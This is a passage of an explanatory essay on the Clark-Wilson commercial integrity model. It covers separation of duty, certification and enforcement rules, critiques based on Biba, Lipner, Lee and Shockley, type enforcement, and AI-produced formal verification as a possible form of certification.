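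An account needs different treatment from a voucher because it may receive hundreds of debits and credits, and an organisation with only a few dozen clerks can't require a different person for every entry. Sandhu therefore lets transactions change an account only as a side effect of a step on a voucher or similar document. The document has perhaps a dozen steps at most, so the system can keep its whole history and use that to separate duties. For the account, the system keeps a shorter history, such as the name of the supervisor who opened it, which is enough to stop that supervisor from approving cheques on the account.

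Some policies require several approvals, or require the same person to perform two steps. *Implementing Transaction Control Expressions by Checking for Absence of Access Rights* (Ammann and Sandhu, 1992) reproduces notation for both from the 1988 proposal. A voucher may require three votes, with a manager's approval counting as two and a supervisor's as one. For a purchase order, the project leader who requested the goods may also have to approve the final order, so the expression marks those two steps as belonging to one person.

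Ammann and Sandhu show why older access control models had trouble with dynamic separation. Most allowed an action if the user held a certain right. To stop a user who prepared a voucher from also issuing the cheque, the system must check that the user does *not* hold the mark showing who prepared the voucher. Ammann and Sandhu had to add this kind of test to the formal model they were using.

Dynamic separation also helps explain why E2 uses triples. The workshop's auditing group wanted to replace the word "user" with "job function" in many places, which would lose little if jobs were fixed. But Nash and Poland point out that tracking each transaction means excluding particular combinations of person, program and data. Once Tom has prepared voucher 17, the system must in effect delete (Tom, issue, (voucher 17)) but keep (Tom, issue, (voucher 18)).

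According to Sandhu, Clark and Wilson thought dynamic separation was very difficult to achieve and should be at most an optional feature in any set of integrity criteria. Sandhu thought it was not terribly difficult, and Nash and Poland's experience supports him. In their design, each data item carries a label with a space for every type of transaction. When a transaction succeeds, the system writes the user's ID in the space for that type, and it refuses anyone whose ID already appears in another space. They found that this was simple to build and added little overhead. However, they warned that the system's designers must understand how the transactions relate, or an unusual but valid state might permit a step that leads to an invalid state.

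Even this rule can block urgent work. Suppose the only supervisor in the office at lunchtime entered an urgent invoice herself that morning. If the system prevents her from verifying it, Nash and Poland expect someone to borrow a password. They would let a clerk run the entry step again, so that the clerk's ID replaces hers and she can verify the invoice. They compare this to crossing out a signature on a document so that someone else can sign.

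Sandhu would also let the system change the name without anyone repeating the step. That seems riskier, because the newly named clerk doesn't enter the invoice again and so loses the chance to notice that something is wrong with it.

### Weak and strong separation

A second person doesn't always add much protection. In key verification, two typists enter the same document and the system compares the results. This catches typing errors but not a forged invoice, which both typists would copy accurately. Two copies of one AI model reading the same invoice might have a similar weakness.

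The group on correspondence with reality called this a weak form of separation. Separation is stronger when two people reach the same result by different methods, as when Beth counts the boxes and Carol compares the invoice with the order. A forged invoice might fool Carol, but Beth would find that the boxes were missing.

Clark and Wilson also recommend arranging tasks so that the people involved have conflicting motives, which makes collusion less likely. For example, someone who has to answer for shortages in a storeroom has a reason not to sign for goods that never came. A computer can't work out who has a motive to do what, so Clark and Wilson expect that people will usually have to judge whether duties are separated well enough.

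Parker and Neumann's summary of the workshop ranks seven practices, from weak to strong:

1. reviewing samples of people's work
2. dual control, such as two people entering the same data
3. giving each step in a sequence to a different worker
4. rotating those workers frequently
5. using different but equivalent checks on the data
6. changing which people perform which steps from one transaction to the next
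7. rotating workers at random.

The order is a matter of judgement, since the group had no way to measure the strength of separation and recommended research to find one. The list also combines protection against collusion with protection against inadequate checks. Random rotation, at the top, makes collusion harder to plan, but if every worker performs the same inadequate check, a forged invoice will pass whoever is on duty. Using different checks helps with that problem, though it does little against two people who have already agreed to cheat.

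The group also suggested reducing the value of the assets that any one worker can access. The assurance group gave the example of a firm requiring one signature on cheques under $1,000 and two on larger ones. But Murray warned that beyond some point, adding people and steps only makes a process more complex, and that the complexity can cause errors or hide them.

### People and accounts

Clark and Wilson acknowledged that separation of duty is difficult to implement on a computer, because the rules must apply to people and the system can identify only accounts. "It is people who commit fraud, not processes or principals," they wrote after the workshop. A principal is an identity registered on the system, such as a user account.

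Suppose Alan obtains a second account in the name of Edward. The list lets Alan authorise orders and Edward record deliveries, and it looks as valid as the one that names Beth. A transaction control expression would also accept the two names. E3 doesn't help, because Alan knows both passwords.

Clark and Wilson could offer no remedy except more separation of duty. The firm should require two people to register a user, and should have procedures that tie each account to a unique person. They did not expect this to be foolproof. Nobody has to produce a birth certificate to get a computer account, and some people manage to get several passports or Social Security numbers. Some users may also object to a unique identifier because it would let others link information about them from different places.

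The workshop's group on identity verification proposed that a person should have only one ID within an organisation. One person should authorise a new account and another should create it, and someone should periodically go out and find the registered users. The group noticed that the one-ID rule conflicted with schemes that protect privacy by giving a person several unlinkable identities. It chose separation of duty "for the moment".

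An overly strict separation rule can lead firms themselves to create extra accounts that defeat it. Murray reports that some applications on IBM's system had fixed rules about which authorities one person could hold. When an employee's job required two authorities that the rules kept apart, managers gave the employee a second user ID. They did so "in all innocence", but it left the controls confused and possibly useless.

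Nash and Poland describe a product that departs more clearly from the rules. The RGL250 was a hand-held device that financial institutions used to protect payment instructions sent between branches. A clerk entered the instruction without giving a name or password. Two officers, one from a Green team and one from a Yellow team, then logged in and approved it, and the device produced an eight-digit code that the receiving branch could check. There were at most twelve officers in all, and only one or two from each team were active each day, to make collusion harder.

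The device broke rule E3 because it didn't authenticate the clerk. The manufacturer also suggested that in small branches one of the device's managers could use a second identity to act as an authorising officer. Even so, several thousand of the devices were in use, and auditors widely accepted them. Nash and Poland explain that the officers were responsible for checking the clerk's work, so the clerk's identity mattered less. They assume that some security authorities thought a manager in a small branch couldn't misuse a second identity without colleagues finding out. The auditors' acceptance suggests that they were willing to rely on supervision outside the computer where the model requires a control inside it, though it doesn't show how much fraud the device prevented.

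### Data with nothing to check against

Separation of duty works on the purchase because Beth can look for the boxes. Clark and Wilson conceded that some data have nothing comparable to check against. The integrity of a weather or election forecast, for example, is hard to discuss until someone can compare the forecast with what happened.

Clark and Wilson thought one limit of their model might be that it is most effective only where the records can be compared with an external reality. A firm forecasting next year's sales, for example, can have one person gather the past figures and another do the calculation. Each may catch the other's mistakes, but neither can check the forecast against sales that haven't happened yet.

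## Certification and enforcement

Clark and Wilson divided their nine rules into enforcement rules, which a computer can apply, and certification rules, which require human judgement. A computer can stop a user from running "pay invoice" by checking a list of permitted users, but it can't determine whether the program does what the firm wants or whether the right people are on the list. The enforcement rules would be the same in a bank or a hospital, while the certification rules let each organisation define what "valid" means for its own records.

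| Rule | Who does the work | The work |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | A person | Judge that the IVPs really establish whether all CDIs are valid |
| C2 | A person | Judge that each TP keeps valid data valid, and list the data it may change |
| C3 | A person | Judge that the permissions separate duties |
| C4 | A person | Judge that each TP logs enough to reconstruct what it did |
| C5 | A person | Judge that each TP converts or rejects every possible outside input |
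| E1 | The computer | Let nothing but a listed TP change a CDI |
| E2 | The computer | Let users run only the programs, on only the data, that their access triples name |
| E3 | The computer | Authenticate each user who tries to run a TP |
| E4 | The computer | Let only certifiers change the lists, and stop them from running what they certify |

The word "certification" confused some early readers because the Orange Book's evaluators used it for one particular procedure. In the comments that Katzke and Ruthberg print, Clark and Wilson explain that they meant any procedure, acceptable in the context, for assuring that a program works correctly. This could be a careful reading of the code or a mathematical proof.

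### Who may change the lists

Under rule E4, only someone authorized to certify programs and permissions may change the lists that state which programs may access which data and which users may run those programs. The rule also bars anyone who can certify a program from running it.

Suppose the firm's accountant, Grace, certifies its programs, but the firm also lets Dave edit the lists. Dave writes a program called "adjust cash", which sends $1,200 to his own bank account and subtracts it from both cash and equity. He adds the entry (Dave, adjust cash, (cash, equity)) and runs the program. The system finds the entry and lets him. The books still balance at $8,800 = $4,000 + $4,800. Rule C2 requires someone to certify "adjust cash", but nothing stops Dave from running it uncertified.

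Letting someone who neither runs nor certifies programs maintain the lists is also risky. Suppose Grace has certified "pay invoice" for cash and accounts payable, and Henry, a technician, maintains the lists. After an update, the program fails with an error message that it has no permission to change equity. Henry adds equity to the program's entry, which removes the only sign that the update had introduced a mistake.

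If Grace could both certify and run programs, she could approve a fraudulent "adjust cash" program of her own and then run it. Rule E4 bars her from running a program she certifies, so this fraud would take at least two people.

According to Clark and Wilson, E4 is the rule that makes the model's controls mandatory, since no user can get around them by editing a list. It restrains Grace much less than it restrains Dave. Clark and Wilson conceded that an integrity system gives its administrators more discretion than a secrecy system does, and so more room for mistakes. The lists are also far more complex than a secrecy label on a document. Clark and Wilson wanted systems built so that a badly set list would block an action by default instead of permitting it.

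The workshop's group on the size of TPs thought that the power to certify belonged to management, with the security officer acting only as its surrogate. It also concluded that TPs are themselves CDIs, so replacing a program is a change to protected data. The group on identity verification warned that updates to the operating software escape the controls on ordinary TPs and so need more human care.

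### Why Clark and Wilson wanted fewer certification rules

Certification is complex and prone to error, and people must repeat it after every program change. Clark and Wilson therefore wanted further research on how to shift as much of the burden as possible to enforcement. Their example was checking the order of steps, which programs had to do themselves.

Suppose the firm has three programs that can pay a supplier, one for invoices, one for deposits and one for instalments. Each has to check that somebody has approved the payment, and Grace has to find that check in all three. If the firm later decides that payments above $1,000 need a second approval, a programmer must change all three programs and Grace must recertify them. If the programmer forgets the one for deposits, large deposits go out with a single approval. If the system itself required approval before payment, the firm would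 change one rule and leave the programs alone.

Notations for such rules now exist. One is TLA+, a language for describing how a system may behave over time. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, explains that it treats a behaviour as a sequence of states and has an "always" operator, written □, for conditions that must hold now and in every later state. For any invoice *i*, the firm could write

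□(paid(*i*) ⇒ approved(*i*)).

If a formula requires every paid invoice to be approved in every state of the system, approval can't come after payment. A tool can check a design against this formula, but Wayne warns that a correct design doesn't automatically become correct code. The system still needs a way to enforce the rule while it runs.

IBM's Conflict Matrix had already moved part of C3 from certification toward enforcement, since people had to judge each conflict only once. The workshop group on the size of TPs found two C rules that systems might eventually enforce, and it worried that labelling them C rules would discourage anyone from trying. Clark and Wilson suggested that a system might verify that different people perform the parts of an operation, but it would have to know which steps belong together, and a person would probably have to supply that list. Enforcement therefore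 reduces how often people must make these judgements, but they still have to make them.

### A solved problem and an open one

The workshop's assurance group reviewed a range of trusted systems, some on the market and others only on paper, and declared enforcement of the E rules "a solved problem". The cheaper systems would withstand only unsophisticated attacks, while the most expensive were meant to withstand highly technical ones. The group did its review during a three-day workshop, so its verdict is better evidence that the rules were feasible than that any given product enforced them well.

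The group was much less satisfied with certification. Besides doubting the induction proof, it noticed that Clark and Wilson seemed to assume a single certifying authority, such as the management of one corporation. If two corporations exchange orders and invoices electronically, neither has obvious authority to certify the other's programs. The group also pointed out that correct data are of little use if an uncertified program displays them. A user might approve a $1,200 payment because a faulty screen showed $120. And since permissions depend on who does which job, a reorganisation can undo a certification even if the software hasn't changed. The group also asked how to calculate an insurance premium for assets protected in this way, but left the question open.

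The assurance group also warned that even strong programs are weak when they run on a weak operating system. For this reason, and because of the danger of superzapping, the E rules need a trusted computing base beneath them.

Parker and Neumann described the Orange Book as dealing with the operating system and the Clark-Wilson model as dealing mainly with the application above it, which made the two look less like rivals. They also thought that a business with imperfect systems could gain from adopting only some of the model's ideas, provided that nobody could compromise the operating system.

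A good trusted computing base is not enough to enforce the Clark-Wilson model. The group on the size of TPs observed that no single process can enforce it, because the result also depends on every application's TPs. People had claimed that a single process could enforce Bell-LaPadula. Security specialists had traditionally considered all applications untrustworthy, and the group suspected that this explained some of their reservations.

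### The size of a transformation procedure

The group on the size of TPs recommended small ones partly so that a manager could grant only the minimum authority a job requires. Small programs are also easier to certify. The group thought that a manager should be able to predict a TP's effect from its name, and it suggested making TPs about the size of things managers already handle, such as a form, a screen or a business transaction. It argued that people can always reach any required degree of confidence that a sufficiently simple process does what it should, by inspecting it or trying every case.

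The assurance group's work suggests that this is too optimistic, because software projects typically fail when parts that work separately do not work together. Splitting programs also lengthens the lists. With four people, going from four programs to twelve raises the number of possible user-program pairings from 16 to 48, and C3 requires someone to judge the whole set. The group on size accepted that too many small pieces become a burden, but preferred to err on the side of small pieces because grouping programs is much easier than dividing them.

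### What organisations adopted

After the 1987 workshop, Stuart Katzke of the National Bureau of Standards set out a plan in which researchers would build prototypes and a second workshop would settle on an integrity policy. A national or federal standard might follow, with tests for whether products conformed to it. The second workshop met in January 1989 but did not settle on a model. Ivan (1991) found in *A Comparison of Data Integrity Models*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, that there was still no acceptable standard for integrity. One obstacle was that each model's creators defined integrity differently.

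The National Computer Security Center published two reports on integrity in 1991. *Integrity in Automated Information Systems* surveyed definitions, mechanisms and models, including Clark and Wilson's. *Integrity-Oriented Control Objectives* proposed additions to the Orange Book. The Defense Department never added them, and the Common Criteria, an international scheme, eventually replaced the Orange Book.

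Clark and Wilson had hoped for an "Orange Book for industry". To earn its higher ratings, a security package would have needed better user authentication and finer rules about who could run which programs. It would also have needed to divide the security officer's job, so that the person who adds users is not the one who writes their permissions. Clark and Wilson thought these changes would be worth much more to businesses than raising existing products to the Orange Book's A or B divisions. The assurance group had urged standards bodies to wait for considerable experience with the rules, and no industry Orange Book appeared. Canada's 1993 evaluation criteria partly met this goal by giving integrity features, including separation of duties, their own ratings.

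The idea of controlling which programs people may run had more success in role-based access control. Ferraiolo and Kuhn described this approach in *Role-Based Access Controls* (1992), borrowing the term "transformation procedure" from Clark and Wilson. An administrator gives permissions to roles, such as "purchasing clerk", and then assigns people to those roles. If ten clerks each need the same six programs, a list of triples has at least 60 entries. With roles, the administrator needs ten entries to assign the clerks to the role and six to give the role its programs.

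Role-based systems adopted much of enforcement rule E2 but not the certification rules. The 2004 American standard for role-based access control covers static and dynamic separation of duty, but the dynamic kind only restricts which roles a person may use in the same session, so someone could prepare a voucher in one session and approve it in another. Nash and Poland's rule would prevent this.

NIST's catalogue of security controls for federal systems, SP 800-53, includes AC-5, "Separation of Duties", which requires an organisation to identify the duties it needs to separate and to define access permissions that support the separation. AC-5 resembles C3, but it leaves the choice of duties to the organisation and does not require certified programs or access triples. Accountants separated duties long before 1987, so the control is weak evidence of Clark and Wilson's influence. Another control,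 SI-10, requires checks on input but, unlike C5, does not require them to work for every possible value.

Shankar, Jaeger and Sailer made a more direct attempt to use the model in *Toward Automated Information-Flow Integrity Verification for Security-Critical Applications* (2006). They thought the burden of formally verifying programs had kept people from checking this kind of integrity on most widely used systems. Their relaxed version, CW-Lite, does not require formal verification and requires fewer input filters. A program needs filters only on inputs that actually receive untrusted data, and the operating system keeps untrusted data away from its other inputs.

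Tools built to check CW-Lite compliance on SELinux, a version of Linux with mandatory controls, revealed several errors in the default policies for two widely used server programs, which were then fixed. The tools check where the filters are but not whether they work. CW-Lite makes the Clark-Wilson model practical largely by giving up the assurance that C2 and C5 were meant to provide.

### Machine-checked proof as certification

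In October 2026, the assumption that formal verification was too expensive became harder to defend. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its Claude model, in a project with the verification firm Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A program called a proof checker tests every step of such a proof. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) had explained that this suits language models because the checker rejects any nonsense a model writes, and the model has to try again.

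EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 test programs built from the libraries exit normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The proofs hold within a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, with a fixed amount of memory and one thread of execution. The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's Russian-language *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

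Formal verification of x86 binaries looks promising for C5, which requires correct behaviour for every possible input. Ordinary tests can only sample the inputs, whereas these proofs cover all of them up to a size limit. The certifier also has less to trust because, as Leip (2026) notes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, a proof about compiled code does not depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

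However, a program can satisfy these proofs and still corrupt a ledger. For example, "pay invoice" could deduct $1,200 from equity instead of accounts payable and still exit normally. Such errors are logic bugs, which Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules of how software should work. To rule them out, someone has to write those rules into a specification and prove that the program meets it.

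Suppose Grace specifies only that if the books balance before "pay invoice" runs, they balance afterwards. A program that does nothing at all meets this specification, and the checker will accept a proof of it. She could instead require that, for a payment of *x*,

cash′ = cash − *x*, payable′ = payable − *x*, equity′ = equity,

where the marks denote balances after the payment. That excludes the idle program and the one that changes equity. But it doesn't mention the separate file of unpaid invoices, so a program that never updates the file still passes, and the firm may pay twice. The single-threaded model would also miss the errors that arise when two payments run at once.

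Anthropic and Theorem avoided much of this work because the libraries came with fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs and check for failures. OpenNET reports that they converted these tests into specifications automatically. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code conforms to a published standard, which shows that proofs can cover more than crashes when someone has already written down the correct behaviour. Few firms have specified their payment rules so precisely. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification and modelling.

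An announcement of "formal verification" can also cover less than buyers expect. In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced a project to verify the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Gunton later found that the work had established strong security properties for certain parts, but also described known limitations and recently discovered gaps.

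Machine-checked proof therefore seems likely to reduce the work required by C2 and C5, especially when certification has to be repeated. If a programmer rewrites "pay invoice" to run faster, Grace can keep her specification and have a model write a new proof, without reading the new code herself. If the firm changes what counts as a valid ledger, she has to revise the specification, but a model can redo the affected proofs. Proof helps less with C3, because a computer can prove that no one on the list can both record a delivery and pay for it, but someone who knows the business still has to decide that those two jobs should be separate.

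## The argument that secrecy labels cannot protect business records

Clark and Wilson's case for separate integrity mechanisms has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In accounting for assets, preventing fraud and error comes before preventing disclosure.
2. Secrecy labels settle which data a user may write, but not how the user may change them.
3. Turning the labels upside down, so that they rank data by integrity instead of secrecy, does not supply what is missing.
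4. Therefore business records need mechanisms distinct from those in the Orange Book.

Clark and Wilson's conclusion goes further than their premises. They examined two earlier attempts to adapt secrecy labels to integrity, but the failure of both does not prove that every attempt must fail. Within a year, two designers of secure systems said they had found a way to adapt the labels.

### Which loss comes first

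Clark and Wilson's evidence for giving priority to fraud and error came from product ratings. The National Computer Security Center had evaluated RACF, ACF/2 and CA-TopSecret, three security packages for IBM mainframes, and given them C ratings because they lacked the kind of mandatory controls described in the Orange Book. Firms still used the packages widely and considered them fairly effective. Clark and Wilson inferred that industry's view of security differed from the Orange Book's.

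The ratings are decent evidence that firms could manage without secrecy labels, but weaker evidence that the packages protected integrity or that firms bought them for that reason. Clark and Wilson thought the packages came closest to a mandatory integrity policy when a firm ran them with CICS or IMS, software that starts application programs for people at terminals. Even then, they expected all three packages to fall short of their model. Firms may have been content with modest protection of both secrecy and integrity.

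Businesses also have secrets, and the 1987 paper conceded that a lot of military data processing exactly matches commercial practice. At the workshop, the assurance group called the phrase "commercial security policy" too narrow because the same rules could protect the commands sent to military equipment or the internal tables of a secure operating system. The group on the size of transformation procedures (TPs) denied that the two sectors had substantially different needs. It said the military emphasized secrecy because, although secrecy and integrity had equal priority when researchers built the early models, they found a solution only for secrecy.

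In the comments that Katzke and Ruthberg print, Clark and Wilson accepted that the distinction between the sectors "should not be made a central issue". They had started from the military model because it was the only formal one available. They said they wanted to make it more likely that a single system could serve both sectors.

This concession weakens the premise but does not refute it. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* says that a defence agency is likely to care more about secrecy and a firm more about the integrity of its assets, but leaves each user to decide what security means. The rest of the argument depends only on the weaker claim that some records do more harm when they are wrong than when they leak, whoever keeps them.

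In *Using mandatory integrity to enforce 'commercial' security* (1988; earlier version in Katzke and Ruthberg), Lee suggested a different contrast. The military more or less trusts people up to the level of their clearance, while a firm that separates duties assumes that any of its employees might steal. Lee wasn't sure whether this difference was superficial or fundamental. It matters for the next premise because a firm that relies on a label check trusts the clerk in a way that separation of duty is meant to avoid.

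### A clerk with permission to write

Suppose the firm puts the label Finance on its ledger and gives Carol, who records invoices, a clearance for Finance. She needs to write to the ledger because each invoice increases accounts payable. If she runs "record invoice", the system compares the program's label, which comes from her clearance, with the ledger's label and allows the change. If she runs a text editor and raises accounts payable from $4,000 to $14,000, the system makes the same comparison and allows that too.

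Clark and Wilson write that under the Orange Book, someone with authority to write an item "may do so in any way he chooses". An access triple specifies the program as well as the user and the data. If the firm lists only "record invoice" for Carol, she can change the ledger only in the ways that program allows, and she cannot open it in a text editor.

Labels therefore don't control how Carol changes the ledger if every program she runs gets the same label. But a designer could give different programs different labels. Parker and Neumann pointed out that the lattice model allows several interpretations of "subject", though the triple is "not directly evident" in the Orange Book. The later replies to Clark and Wilson make use of this freedom of interpretation.

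### Biba's rules

Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation had already adapted labels to integrity, in work for the US Air Force during the 1970s. According to Ivan, Biba defined integrity as a guarantee that a subsystem will perform as its creator intended. The rules reverse Bell and LaPadula's. Instead of stopping secrets from flowing down to people with low clearances, they stop unreliable data from flowing up into reliable data. Writing *I* for integrity level, the strict version of the policy has two rules:

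- A program may read data only if *I*(data) ≥ *I*(program).
- A program may write data only if *I*(program) ≥ *I*(data).

Now take "pay invoice", the ledger and an amount that a clerk types. The ledger has High integrity, and typed input has Low integrity because it could contain anything. "Pay invoice" has to write the ledger and read the amount, so the rules require

*I*(ledger) ≤ *I*(pay invoice) ≤ *I*(typed amount).

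No level lets "pay invoice" both read the typed amount and change the ledger, because the ledger ranks above the amount. The program can't read the amount if it runs at High, and it can't change the ledger if it runs at Low.

The firm could rate typed input High. The clerk's session would then have to run at High to produce it, and a High session may write to the ledger. Biba's rules treat running a program as reading it, so the clerk could run only High programs. But even a perfectly reliable text editor would let the clerk enter any balance.

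Biba also described looser versions. Under one, the low-water-mark policy, a program may read anything, but its integrity level falls to that of the lowest-level data it has read. "Pay invoice" would start at High, drop to Low after reading the amount, and no longer be able to write to the ledger. Ivan adds that a program can regain its old level only if someone reinitialises the whole system.

The ring policy (no relation to the protection rings discussed below) keeps the levels fixed but lets a program read data at any level, so "Pay invoice" could work. In a 1985 paper that Katzke and Ruthberg reprint, W. Earl Boebert of Honeywell and R. Y. Kain of the University of Minnesota object that this policy also lets a High session run a program of any integrity. A Trojan horse could therefore damage the ledger.

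Under the strict rules, a typed amount can enter the ledger only if a security officer or "trusted process" exempt from those rules moves it there. Clark and Wilson called this clearly unrealistic, since accepting input is the most common thing a system does. Their own model also needs a trusted program at this point, which they call a "transformation procedure", but rule C5 specifies what the program must do and requires someone to certify it, while Biba's model places no requirements on an exempt program.

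Clark and Wilson's other criticism seems stronger. Even with the exception, Biba's rules have no equivalent of E1, the rule that only listed programs may change an item. If the "record delivery" program and the cash account are both High, the program may change the cash balance. A firm could add more levels, but levels form a single ranking, and the firm has no reason to rank cash above or below the stock file.

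Boebert and Kain offer a deeper reason for the difficulty. Secrecy rules can work even if every program is hostile, because they depend on the circumstances in which a program runs. Integrity rules can't protect against hostile programs in this way, since a hostile program with permission to change the ledger can write the wrong figure. Boebert and Kain concluded that secrecy levels belong naturally to the running session and integrity levels to the program itself. This conclusion came two years before Clark and Wilson's paper and supports its emphasis on certifying programs.

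### Lipner's separate lists

In 1982 Steven Lipner of Digital Equipment Corporation proposed a scheme for commercial use that relied on the other part of a label, its categories. According to Clark and Wilson, Lipner saw that categories could distinguish ordinary users from systems programmers and security officers. He also recognised that only certified production programs should manipulate a firm's data, which is close to Clark and Wilson's rule E1.

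But with labels, Lipner had to attach users to programs and users to data separately. Suppose Carol may run "record invoice" and "correct balance", and may work on accounts payable and the stock file. The firm wants her to use "correct balance" only on the stock file, after a storeroom count. Separate lists of her programs and her data can't express this limit because they permit all four pairings, so she can also use "correct balance" to change what the firm owes a supplier.

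Lipner came closer by combining secrecy labels with Biba's integrity labels, but Clark and Wilson argued that the combination still could not effectively tie an item to particular programs. Their case against adapting the lattice is good against ranked levels and separate lists, but it does not settle what a designer could do by giving each program its own label.

### Two mechanisms in Multics

Clark and Wilson's example of distinct mechanisms was Multics, an operating system that Honeywell sold. Its developers had added secrecy labels so that military sites could use it at several classification levels, and it had earned a B2 rating. Multics also had protection rings. A program in an outer ring cannot directly access protected data in an inner ring and has to call a program there to do the work. A firm could put the ledger and the "pay invoice" program in an inner ring and leave the text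 editor in an outer one.

According to Clark and Wilson, the designers of Multics built the rings specifically so that only authorised programs could manipulate a database, which the labels could not have ensured. Multics shows that one system can contain both mechanisms, but not that a system needs both, because its designers might have found a way to do both jobs with one. Rings are also fairly coarse, since they don't by themselves stop a faulty payroll program in the same ring from changing the ledger.

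### Lee's programs with two labels

Theodore Lee worked for Trusted Information Systems, a company that specialised in secure computing. Lee's reply dropped integrity levels altogether and used only categories, which have no ranking. It also gave each program two labels, one for what it reads and one for what it changes. The view-minimum *V* is the set of categories that input must carry, and the alter-maximum *A* is the set of categories that the program may write. For data with label *L*, the rules are:

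- A program may write the data only if *L* ⊆ *A*.
- A program may read the data only if *V* ⊆ *L* or *A* ⊆ *L*.

For an ordinary program, *V* and *A* are the same, and the rules reduce to Biba's. A program whose *V* and *A* differ is "partially trusted". It may turn one kind of data into another, but only the kinds named in its labels.

Suppose Dave's job is to pay invoices. Whatever he types gets the label {payer}, and the ledger has the label {ledger}. "Pay invoice" has *V* = {payer} and *A* = {ledger}. It can read Dave's input because {payer} ⊆ {payer}, and it can read and write the ledger because {ledger} ⊆ {ledger}. Dave's text editor has *V* = *A* = {payer}, so it can't write the ledger. If Carol types an amount, it gets the label {recorder}, and "pay invoice" can't read it. The labels now distinguish "pay invoice" from the editor and keep Carol from paying invoices.

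A person must still decide which roles conflict, so that nobody holds two of them, and must certify "pay invoice" before giving it these labels. Lee listed eight such administrative steps. He believed a system rated B1 or higher could enforce Clark and Wilson's policy "in an entirely natural way" if it supported these labels.

The labels fit less naturally once the firm divides its ledger. If cash has the label {cash} and accounts payable has the label {payable}, then "pay invoice" has *A* = {cash, payable}. It may write both accounts but can't read either, because neither account's label contains both categories. Lee acknowledged that a program could not accept data from any one of several sources. One remedy was to replace *V* with a list of acceptable sets, which he admitted "begins to be complicated" and would increase overhead. Another was to insert a small trusted program between "pay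 invoice" and each kind of data.

In Lee's model, "pay invoice" also can't notify Dave that the payment has gone through, because Dave's session can't read anything the program writes. Lee proposed an extra category for signals between programs. The model can still work, but it needs a good deal of mechanism to enforce a rule that Clark and Wilson state as a list.

### Shockley's labels and triples

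William Shockley of Gemini Computers replied at about the same time. Katzke and Ruthberg printed his paper, which also appeared in the proceedings of the National Computer Security Center's *11th National Computer Security Conference* (1988). He disputed both of Clark and Wilson's main conclusions, or at least the inference that lattice policies were useless for this purpose.

Shockley gave every account an integrity category of its own. The label on a stored program lists the categories of all the accounts for which someone has certified it. "Pay invoice" therefore carries *cash* and *payable*, while the text editor carries neither. A further rule, which he took from earlier work by Shirley and Schell, restricts what a session may run:

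categories(program) ⊇ categories(data the session may write).

A session that may write cash and accounts payable can run "pay invoice" but not the editor. If the session were also allowed to write equity, it could no longer run "pay invoice", because nobody has certified that program for equity. The program's label therefore serves the same purpose as the list in E1.

He used categories in a similar way to keep programmers, certifiers and clerks apart. A programmer's clearance covers only uncertified files. A certifier can copy a new program into a workspace and study it there, but can't alter it and isn't cleared to read any account. The certifier then installs the program by giving it a label that names the accounts it may change.

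Every session that runs a TP in this design is trusted, because it has permissions that an ordinary session wouldn't have under Biba's rules. Shockley called this "probably the most disconcerting notion" in the paper. He defended it by pointing out that each session can reach only the accounts named in its labels, and only through a program certified for those accounts. This trust is much narrower than the kind Biba's exception allows.

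Labels alone could not control which data a user changed with each program. Suppose someone has certified "correct balance" for both stock and accounts payable, and Carol has clearance for both because she also runs "record invoice". The labels would let her use "correct balance" on accounts payable, the same problem Lipner's lists had. Clark had insisted, when presenting the 1987 paper, that a system must be able to prevent this. Shockley's solution was to store the access triples in a protected database, which the trusted computing base consults at login before starting a session that runs a TP.

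Shockley classed this check as discretionary, meaning only that it doesn't follow from a permanent rule about where information may flow. He thought the system would enforce it as strictly as the labels. Murray, in one of the workshop papers, doubted that the word was useful, since even a secrecy label depends on one person to classify the document and another to clear the reader. He preferred to ask when a control becomes fixed and who decides it. In Shockley's design, a certifier fixes the program's label at installation, and an administrator can change Carol's triples later.

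The design proves that the rules and a lattice can coexist, though Shockley admitted that it was virtually certain to succeed. Dorothy Denning had shown in the 1970s that any consistent policy on information flow can be expressed as a lattice. A designer can therefore always put that part of a policy into labels and handle "everything else" with trusted programs and further checks. Here, "everything else" includes the triples, which are central to Clark and Wilson's model.

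### Types, domains and capabilities

Boebert and Kain started from a problem in secrecy. A secure system must print a document's classification at the top and bottom of every page. One program adds these markings and another sends the pages to the printer. No page should reach the printer unmarked or have its markings altered on the way.

Integrity levels don't help much here. If marked pages have the same level as unmarked pages or a lower one, a hostile program can remove the markings. If marked pages have a higher level, data must move up in integrity at each stage, so each program along the way needs an exemption. A payment has the same structure, where the typed amount corresponds to the unmarked page and the ledger entry to the marked one.

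Their alternative, type enforcement, gives each piece of data a type and runs each program in a domain. A table then states what programs in each domain may do to data of each type:

| Domain | Unmarked pages | Marked pages |
|---|---|---|
| User's programs | Read and change | No access |
| Marking program | Read | Read and change |
| Printing program | No access | Read |

A companion table states which domain may call which. The user's programs may call the marking program, which may call the printing program, but the user's programs can't call the printing program directly. The table shows that only the marking program produces marked pages. Proving that it marks them correctly is a separate and smaller task, just as certifying "pay invoice" is separate from checking that nothing else can change the ledger.

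For the firm, one type would cover the amounts the clerk keys in, and another would cover ledger entries. "Pay invoice" would run in its own domain, where it could read the keyed amounts and change the ledger. The clerk's other programs could only create keyed amounts. This expresses E1 directly, and no program needs an exemption. Boebert and Kain also showed how to fill in the tables to reproduce Biba's strict rules, so type enforcement is more general than those rules.

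Lee replied that categories and partially trusted programs could reproduce the table for printing. He agreed with Boebert and Kain about integrity levels and conceded that his model had no equivalent of their table of permitted calls. The disagreement was therefore mostly about notation, and Boebert and Kain's tables are considerably easier to read.

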